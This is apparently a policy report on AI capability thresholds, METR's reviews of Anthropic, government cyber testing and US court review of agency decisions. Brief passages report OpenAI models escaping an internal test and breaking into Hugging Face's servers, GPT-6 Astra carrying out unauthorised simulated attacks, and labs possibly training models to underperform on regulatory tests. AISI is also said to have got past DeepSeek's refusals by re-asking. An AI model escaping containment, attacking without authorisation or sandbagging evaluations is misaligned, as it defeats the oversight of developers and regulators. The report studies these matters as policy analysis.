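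Anthropic could no longer show that Opus 4 was well below the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it had not established that the model was above it either. Under its "cannot rule out" standard, Anthropic had to add protections unless it could show that a model was far from the threshold, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution.

OpenAI went further in December 2025 by taking precautions for models it had not yet tested, based on the trend in earlier models' scores. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag hacking test in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan and evaluate "as though each new model could reach" High.

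The Astra decision in August 2026 rested on more direct evidence. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* that OpenAI had preliminary results from its own tests of the model, along with experts' assessments. OpenAI again concluded that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical threshold, and announced this the next day. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra later in the year, so the August statement was not a decision that the model was too dangerous to sell.

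Anthropic has also taken precautions after deciding that a model was below a threshold. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force for AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write a detailed case about the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. Anthropic still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

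### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. It based this on what it expected future models to do. Anthropic set out two ways to meet the threshold. In the simpler one, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost.

The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models. Doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

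The definition contains several standards of proof. The doubling need only be expected, but it must also be "plausible" that automated research accounts for a substantial part of it, and "likely" that progress would speed up further if the trend continued.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how Anthropic's position changed in the documents it filed before going public. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had previously recognised one late, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

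A day earlier, Anthropic had published a technical report on its newest model, Mythos 5.2, which concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since the report is about a single model and the November statement is about where the company's research is heading. The November statement is poor support for restricting a specific model, because Anthropic did not name one that had crossed the threshold.

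The standard here is "expected soon", and a company preparing for a danger has good reason to use it. By the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is finished and its results may already be in use. But outsiders cannot check an expectation the company doesn't explain. Zinner notes that the filing names no future models and gives no size or date for the expected acceleration.

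Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to attempt ambitious security projects, test its models' behaviour more systematically, and get better at finding jailbreaks itself. It also plans to log all critical work on developing its models and use AI to search the logs for threats. It must publish reports on this work, with at least one outside review. In the November filing, it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

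### What METR agreed with

The evaluation group METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) said that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used a model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

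METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the risk that Anthropic's models might act against their developers' wishes. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their review but did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but mainly because its models were not capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

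Agreement that the risk is low matters less than the reason for it, because the reason affects whether the conclusion will apply to better models. Safeguards that kept the risk low might also protect against a better model, but if the risk is low because the models are weak, the conclusion will stop being true as they improve.

In November METR published two more documents, based on much greater access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

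METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public report in August had put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Even so, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

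METR also measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the true figure is equally likely to be above or below 1.9, and the interval describes the spread, the chance that it exceeds 2 is roughly 40%. The answer then depends on the standard:

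| Standard | Had the pace doubled? |
|---|---|
| Cannot rule out | Yes, because a 40% chance is far too high to dismiss |
| More likely than not | No, because 40% is below half |
| Expected soon | Yes, if progress keeps accelerating |

The 40% figure depends on an uncertain measurement. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI would account for about 0.7 of the central estimate of 1.9 times the old rate, and progress without it would have run at about 1.2 times that rate.

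In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, and she had neither taken part in the project nor seen the unredacted report. So even specialists using the same definition disagree about whether Anthropic has met it.

Other readers are at a greater disadvantage. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material included forecasts of how future models would perform, the kind of evidence that the 10 November determination depended on. METR could describe in general terms what was missing and whether it affected the conclusions, which helps but doesn't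 let anyone else check the reasoning.

### Whether a regulator can borrow a company's threshold

There are good reasons to base a legal restriction on a company's own threshold. The company would find it awkward to argue that a threshold it set itself was arbitrary or technically mistaken. Lawmakers have already built on companies' frameworks, which GovAI calls a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. An absolute threshold also means the regulator doesn't have to rely on an unreliable ranking of models, at least when it only has to show that a model is dangerous.

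The company also has evidence that nobody else can collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the Mythos family brought a single jump and progress was otherwise no faster than before, but the unreleased models made that argument untenable. He suggests that Congress demand the full METR report.

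The thresholds are less useful for regulating the whole industry. If a regulator held each company to its own policy, it could restrict an OpenAI model for a hacking ability that an Anthropic model was free to have, because Anthropic never set a limit on it. If the regulator instead applied OpenAI's description to every company, it would have to define what counts as a well-defended system and as meaningful help, which would amount to writing its own threshold.

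A regulator would also have to decide what the threshold is for. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and in July the government agreed to a wide release of GPT-5.6. A regulator that treated a High rating as grounds for taking a model off the market would be using OpenAI's label for a purpose that neither OpenAI nor the government gave it.

Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and changed the wording of the AI-research threshold in April and July. The July revision made clear that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, since steady progress may well stay steady instead of accelerating out of control. But the change also ruled out one way of meeting the threshold, and four months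 later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading AI company to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it is technically below it. If he is right, companies use their thresholds as aids to judgment, and a regulator who enforced the exact wording would be stricter than the companies in some cases and more lenient in others. The regulator could adopt the text as it stood on a certain date, but the company's tests would gradually stop matching it.

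The most serious problem is that regulators can't tell from a precautionary statement how likely the danger is. OpenAI could truthfully have said that it couldn't rule out Astra being at the Critical level whether it put the chance at 5% or 60%. How likely a danger must be before a government should act depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting, which are different for a company adding a filter to its own product and a government taking that product away from everyone. A regulator who cites the company's statement as a finding that the model is dangerous claims more than the company did.

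It may also lead companies to make fewer such statements. Of two companies with equally capable models, one might test thoroughly and announce that it can't rule out a dangerous ability, while the other runs a few easy tests and announces nothing. If the regulator restricts the first company's model, it punishes the better testing and gives both companies a reason to test less thoroughly next time.

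A company can face legal claims if it hides a serious risk from people buying its shares, so it has a reason to disclose besides fear of a regulator. Anthropic disclosed in a document for investors that it had met its AI-research threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. But such a filing covers risks to the business and may contain little about any one model.

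A regulator could reduce the penalty for candour by treating a company's precautionary statement as a reason to test both its model and comparable models from companies that have made no such statement.

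## How do governments test models, and who sees the results?

The US and British governments both test leading AI models, often before the public can use them. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes many of its scores. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published detailed results for Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, but the government classifies the benchmark it uses to decide which new models need an early review. An American company may therefore learn less about how its own model was tested than the public knows about the tests of DeepSeek's models.

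### The classified US benchmark

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to develop the classified tests, which measure only hacking ability. Under the text in the Federal Register, the agencies determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA makes "such a determination". Read literally, this sentence means that the director only sets the threshold. Just Security, a law and policy journal, takes the sentence to mean that the NSA also decides which models have reached it. One agency would then do both, though its director must consult other officials.

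The scheme is voluntary. A developer can give the government up to 30 days' early access to a model, ask whether a model it is still building qualifies, and help choose the trusted partners who get access next. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer is not guaranteed to see the assessment of its own model. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer cannot sue under it.

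*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the scheme voluntary in name only. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic lost two models to export controls, and every other developer could see what might happen if it refused.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, pointed out that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model." It warned that reviews could miss dangerous models if their developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short.

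In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien collected similar worries from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Theo Bearman wanted the criteria to include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He also saw no role in the order for independent testers, and noted that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. O'Brien thought the benchmark should cover models that companies never release, because developers use their most capable models internally first.

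### A framework few people have seen

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the agencies had finished the framework for early access. The official admitted it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy, a non-profit group suing to see the framework, quotes the remark in its *Complaint* (2026).

White House staff went through the document the next day with selected companies, including Nvidia, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House left most open-source developers out of the preview, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

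Little has leaked about the framework's contents. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it explicitly places no restriction on open models once their developers have released them. If the government held back a closed model because of its hacking ability, an already released open model with the same ability could therefore stay in use. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether companies could share covered models with foreign governments.

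Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It narrowed its request two weeks later. The administration then declined to produce the documents despite an agreement it had made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's reply of 30 October, which withheld 30 records, or 60 pages:

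- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cited as the record covering its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, naming the trusted partners that could use a covered model before its release.

The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for national security secrets. That exemption applies only to properly classified information, which seems to conflict with the official's statement in August. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the document afterwards.

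The first of the 28 messages went out more than a month before the framework's date, in the week the government cleared Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 for approved customers. Officials were therefore choosing who could use these models before they had finished writing the rules.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. Even if Protect Democracy won its whole case, the tests would stay secret, because the group has not asked for the benchmark or the threshold.

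### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

AISI tests models' hacking ability in two ways. It uses short tasks that each test one skill, at four levels from novice to expert. It also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to finish, which it did three times, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

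AISI then tested GPT-5.5, which finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also lists average scores on the expert-level short tasks: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts.

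These tests clearly separate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 from older models, but hardly separate the two from each other. AISI's first report gave Mythos Preview 73% on expert tasks. AISI's later figure for Mythos Preview is closer to GPT-5.5's score than to that 73%, perhaps because the set of tasks had changed. On The Last Ones, the first version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had five successes between them, split three and two, which is as even as five can be. The newer version of Mythos Preview led by six to two, but two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six.

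More attempts would not cost much. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so a hundred runs would cost about $8,500, though newer models may be more expensive. But extra runs would only show more precisely how well a model attacks this one network, and AISI had just two ranges in May.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also acknowledged that its ranges have no active defenders and that a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. For those reasons, it would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It expects that ranges without defences will soon be too easy to separate the best models, and it calls its time horizons "inexact predictors" of performance.

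The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, then revised this to every 4.7 months in February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster rate, and AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

The official results agree fairly well with Epoch AI's comparison of public benchmarks, which showed Mythos ahead mainly on harder tests. According to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*, Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of the second-easiest tasks in AISI's April tests, about the same as its rivals. It did stand out on the long attack. The results also support Anthropic's claim of a leap in hacking ability, but they don't show that only Anthropic made that leap. AISI concluded that such abilities are increasingly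 a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, other companies' models will gain them too.

GPT-5.5 was also easier to get. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out on 30 April that it was already on general sale, unlike Mythos. A regulator who read AISI's results that day would have had little reason to restrict only Mythos Preview. The regulator would have had a better reason two weeks later, when AISI had tested a stronger model that was also called Mythos Preview. An order based on such tests should state which version of the model it covers.

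### Official tests of Chinese models

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI committed itself to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them to suit the results. Two of the nine were not public. These are some of the scores:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
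| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (programming, not public) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Combined score for all nine | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

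CAISI calculates the combined score with a version of item response theory. A lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, which would raise a 50% chance to 75%. Digital Today reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 200 points above Kimi K2.5, previously the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, and said this made it three times more likely to solve a task. That can't be right for a task Kimi solves half the time, because tripling a 50% chance would give 150%. Both institutes have since tested a newer Kimi model, K3.

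The margins in the table are 95% intervals, which don't account for the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on four mathematics and science benchmarks out of the nine used, but trails it by 199 points overall. CAISI gave each field equal weight, and DeepSeek would have come out ahead if only mathematics had counted.

AISI tested the same model on hacking alone and got more mixed results. On short tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when it was released, so DeepSeek's lag on long attacks must be more than seven months. AISI put the gap for Chinese models at 4 to 7 months, which fits GLM-5.2, the other model it tested, better than it fits DeepSeek. It treated the range results as weaker evidence because they came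 from fewer tests. It also thought it had probably underestimated both models slightly because it had not tuned its set-up to them.

In June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese models as good as the best American ones at cybersecurity. But CAISI's and AISI's results for DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 show them several months behind. The two institutes also set different token limits. CAISI allowed 1 million tokens per hacking task, by a weighted count, while AISI allowed 2.5 million on short tasks and 100 million on the cyber range. Because small token budgets hold back the strongest models most, CAISI may have understated GPT-5.5's lead.

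A weaker substitute can still be useful to an attacker if it is cheap. A full run at The Last Ones cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could try it roughly 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6. The extra attempts don't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time. DeepSeek's safeguards were hardly an obstacle, since AISI got past the occasional refusal by asking again.

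### The case for secret tests

A government has good reasons not to publish the hacking tasks it uses to test models. Some may depend on unfixed flaws, and publishing those would show attackers what to target. The choice of tasks could also reveal which systems the NSA is most worried about.

Developers might also train their models on published tasks. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI company, told Axios that AI labs could try to "game" benchmarks to get around regulation. A company that wanted to avoid a review would try to make its model score badly, the opposite of what it does for advertising. It could train the model to refuse the test's specific tasks while leaving the underlying skill intact.

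DeepSeek did well on several public benchmarks and badly on PortBench, more likely because the older public benchmarks were saturated than because PortBench is private. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, has almost the same pattern of scores, and both models also did badly on hacking tasks that CAISI took from a university's online training platform. A new public test might also have shown how far DeepSeek trailed the best models, at least until developers trained on it.

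Governments have less reason to hide the threshold. A company that knows the threshold might aim just below it, but if its model really is less capable as a result, the rule has worked.

The government has the least reason to keep its procedure secret, including how a company applies, how long a review takes and how officials choose trusted partners. It argues that it derived the list of partners from companies' confidential customer lists. That is a reason to withhold the partners' names, especially since hackers may want to attack firms with early access to a powerful model, but it isn't a reason to withhold the selection criteria.

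### The case against

Secret tests can contain errors that nobody outside the government can find. An outside researcher found the grading fault in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard by re-examining its runs. A classified benchmark could have the same kind of fault. The developer might suspect one if the official score was far from the developer's own result, but it couldn't show what had gone wrong without the tasks or the run records.

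Unequal treatment would also be hard to detect. Suppose the secret threshold is 60, and the first section's invented models, A to D, found 62, 64, 61 and 59 of 100 hidden flaws. If the regulator restricts only A, its developer may learn that A scored above the threshold, but not that B and C did too, or that D fell short by one flaw, which could easily be luck. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who blocks one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. It has no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would find it very difficult to tell under the present secrecy.

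Protect Democracy argues that courts cannot review an action they cannot identify. Judges can sometimes examine classified evidence in private, but a company first needs to know that there is an action to challenge.

Secrecy can also slow safety research. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of August, OpenAI and two independent groups had published long analyses of the incident. Protect Democracy points out that researchers working on remedies can't know whether the government's review tests for this behaviour. In Britain, AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, and other researchers can at least compare their results with that finding.

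### Partial disclosure

AISI's reports show that a government can publish a lot about a test without revealing its tasks. They give the number of steps in The Last Ones (32), the number of attempts each model had and the token budget, none of which helps a developer train a model to pass. The NSA could describe its threshold in the same way, for example as finishing an attack of a stated length in at least three of ten attempts with 100 million tokens. The difficulty of the test would still be somewhat uncertain, but companies would know roughly what the government considers dangerous, and Congress could debate whether the threshold was reasonable.

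The government could also show each developer its own results alongside its competitors' scores, labeled with letters instead of names. Executive Order 14409 already allows agencies to share assessments, so this wouldn't require a new law. In the invented case, A's developer would see that two of its three competitors had also passed the threshold and could ask why it alone faced a restriction. There are so few leading companies that developers would probably guess whose score was whose. Including only competitors' models that are already on sale would reduce the harm from such guesses, since developers can test those models themselves, but it would leave out unreleased models, which may be the most capable.

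Neither measure would show whether officials had changed the tasks or the threshold after seeing the scores. The NSA could follow CAISI's example and fix its tests in advance, then leave a sealed copy with an inspector general or a court. A reviewer with a security clearance could later compare the copy with what the agency did.

Outside evaluators could do some of this checking. Bearman proposed standards that would let qualified third parties test models alongside the government. METR examined confidential evidence at Anthropic and reported on it publicly. Independent testers with clearances could do the same at the NSA, as long as the agency couldn't choose only reviewers who agreed with it.

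The government could also publish old tests once they no longer helped compare the best models. It could release the tasks, along with the scores and records of past runs, after software makers had fixed any flaws the tasks relied on. A company would get this evidence too late to prevent a restriction on its model, but researchers could check whether the government had graded the models correctly and applied the same threshold to all of them.

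## How have US courts reviewed decisions that single out one company?

Between 7 August and 25 September 2026, US courts ruled on five challenges to Pentagon decisions that labelled a particular company a security risk. The Chinese companies DJI (drones), Hesai (laser sensors for cars) and WuXi AppTec (research and manufacturing for drug companies) brought one each. Anthropic brought the other two, because the Pentagon had used two statutes to shut it out of military contracts. The companies won all or part of four cases and lost the fifth. None of the judges had to assess a test of what an AI model can do, so the rulings apply to benchmarks only by analogy.

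### How a court checks an agency's decision

The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies make decisions, requires courts to set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the judge examines the administrative record, the material the agency had before it, and asks whether the agency reasoned properly from it. The judge does not decide what the agency should have done. An agency fails this review if it relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that conflicts with its own evidence.

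An agency's factual findings need substantial evidence, meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. This is a low bar, and judges uphold findings that they might not have made themselves. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) that this standard and the arbitrary-and-capricious standard are the same when the dispute is about factual support. Courts are also "extremely deferential" when an agency's decision involves both national security and foreign affairs.

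The Chenery principle, named after a Supreme Court case from the 1940s, is an important protection for companies. It allows a court to uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. If those grounds are bad, neither the agency's lawyers nor the judge can substitute better ones, although the agency can usually decide again.

### Ambiguous evidence and misread evidence

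Congress requires the Secretary of Defense to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. A listed company can't contract with the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, and it loses access to some Department of Energy funding. The Pentagon first listed DJI in 2022. DJI argued that its January 2025 listing was unlawful because the Pentagon had given it no notice, lacked evidence, ignored similar companies and withheld part of its reasoning. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected every argument except the one about the withheld reasoning in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026).

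The parties disputed the evidence for the Pentagon's claim that DJI was knowingly receiving Chinese state aid. The Pentagon cited a news article reporting that the Chinese government had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and that such a centre "enjoys" cash subsidies and tax breaks. DJI replied that this showed only that it was eligible for the money. Garcia held that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that DJI was receiving it, especially since the article also described DJI's history of seeking and getting other subsidies. Even if the article could be read either way, the Pentagon was entitled to choose between the readings.

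The Pentagon did worse against WuXi a week earlier. WuXi shares made up 5.32% of a fund linked to a state-owned Chinese aviation group, but the Pentagon had listed the company partly on the basis that the fund held 5.32% of WuXi's shares. WuXi calculated that the fund's stake had been worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of the company.

The Pentagon also claimed that WuXi had received official approval for drug studies that it ran with a military hospital and with universities supervised by China's defence-science agency. But the Chinese government's table of approvals listed mostly global drug companies as the applicants, and WuXi only as an outside laboratory. It also listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for one of the studies, and the judge remarked that the Pentagon's logic would make the university a Chinese military company too.

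The government's lawyers argued that a finding can stand even if the evidence also supports the opposite view. The judge accepted this rule but held that it did not help the government, because the Pentagon had misstated its sources rather than interpreted them. The judge also refused to decide whether the fund's much smaller stake would have been enough, because the Pentagon had never considered this.

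The Pentagon had said each of its three reasons was enough on its own, so WuXi had to show that all three were probably flawed. It did, and the court barred the Pentagon from enforcing the listing while the case continues.

### Similar companies left off the list

DJI complained that the Pentagon had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen or Nissan. It said all three had the same Chinese state recognition as DJI and made products with military uses, and that the Pentagon had never explained why it treated DJI differently.

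Garcia objected that the administrative record contained no such facts about the three companies. He added that DJI would have lost even if its facts were right, because nothing suggested that the Pentagon had ever considered listing those companies. The precedents DJI cited involved agencies that had ruled on several similar cases and treated them differently. In one, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had approved two bitcoin products and then rejected a third that seemed much the same. An agency that departs from its own earlier position in a similar case has to explain why. But Garcia would not require the Pentagon to investigate every comparable company in the world before listing one.

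A regulator could use the same distinction to defend a restriction on one AI model. In the invented case from the first section, model A finds 62 of 100 hidden flaws and model B finds 64. If the regulator tests only A and restricts it, A's developer will complain that B is still on sale. By Garcia's reasoning, the developer would probably lose. The developer would have a much better case if the regulator had reviewed and cleared B a month earlier, because the regulator would then have to explain how A differed.

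The outcome would be harder to predict if the regulator tested all four models, restricted A and said nothing about the others. Garcia did not have to decide whether an agency must have chosen to leave a rival alone or need only have considered it. Testing the rivals would at least put their scores in the record. The US government has also begun to take positions on individual models, agreeing in July to the wide release of GPT-5.6. If it now restricted a similar model, its position would be more like the Securities and Exchange Commission's than the Pentagon's, though it could reply that an informal agreement with OpenAI was not an official ruling.

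One drawback of this approach is that a regulator has less to explain if it tests fewer rival models. But this helps only a regulator that claims A is dangerous in itself. A regulator that restricts A for being more dangerous than its rivals needs evidence for that comparison, because its reasoning depends on it.

### Reasons the company cannot see

DJI won on a section of the Pentagon's report headed "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base". The Pentagon had blacked out every word below the heading. The trial judge upheld the finding anyway, using arguments from the government's briefs and facts from other parts of the report. Garcia held that this violated the Chenery principle. The public record didn't show why the Pentagon had reached its conclusion, and the hidden text might have had nothing to do with the facts its lawyers cited.

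It was a limited victory, because Garcia left DJI on the list. Congress allows the government to show a judge classified evidence for these listings in private, without the company present. Garcia therefore sent the case back so that the trial judge could read the hidden passage, decide whether it justified the finding, and consider whether DJI or its lawyers should see any of it.

The NSA's classified hacking benchmark would raise the same problem. If a restriction rested on that benchmark, a court could probably uphold it after reading the results in private. The court could not uphold it based on public benchmark scores that the agency hadn't relied on, however convincing they were. A judge who reads the classified results alone is unlikely to notice a faulty grader, so the developer would have good reason to ask that at least its lawyers or an expert with a security clearance see them.

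### Notice before the decision

The US Constitution forbids the government from depriving a person, including a company, of liberty or property without due process. A government label that damages a company's reputation isn't enough to trigger this protection. The company must also have lost a legal right, such as the right to compete for government contracts, or the label must have largely shut it out of its line of business.

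DJI argued only that the label had largely shut it out of its business. It lost because it was still the market leader, with 90% of the world's consumer drone market by one estimate. Four days later, Hesai won by pointing to the contracts it could no longer compete for, as Garcia explained in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). The two companies were on the same list and faced the same bans, so the outcomes differed mostly because their lawyers had made different arguments.

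Garcia held that the Pentagon should have told Hesai it planned to list the company, shown it the unclassified evidence, and let it reply, at least in writing, before making the decision final. A company that sees the evidence only afterwards can't correct mistakes before officials decide. WuXi, for example, first saw the report with the 5.32% error during its lawsuit, although it had met Pentagon officials and written to them beforehand. Hesai did not have to prove that its reply would have changed the result, because the court could not assume the reply would have made no difference.

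The government can postpone notice in an emergency, but it must make a "particularized" case that warning the specific company would do harm, not just a general appeal to national security. Garcia cited one case in which officials seized a yacht without warning because the owner could have moved or hidden it, and another in which the government closed a foreign mission without a prior hearing because international relations were volatile. The Pentagon argued that companies might use a warning to conceal their ties to the Chinese state. Garcia found that the Pentagon had not explained how Hesai could do this when its shares were publicly traded and it already knew of the Pentagon's interest.

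A regulator could most easily use the yacht argument to justify restricting an AI model without advance notice if anyone can download the model. If news of the plan got out, people could copy the model, and no later order would bring the copies back. The argument is weaker for a closed model, which its developer can switch off at any time. The regulator would then need evidence that attackers were already using the model, or would do serious harm before the developer could reply. *Hesai* sets no minimum period for a reply, so a few days might be enough.

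Notice would also let the developer add other test results to the record, including its rivals' scores. That could help the developer avoid the difficulty DJI had with Volkswagen and the others.

### Anthropic's win in California

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. About an hour later, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. He formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

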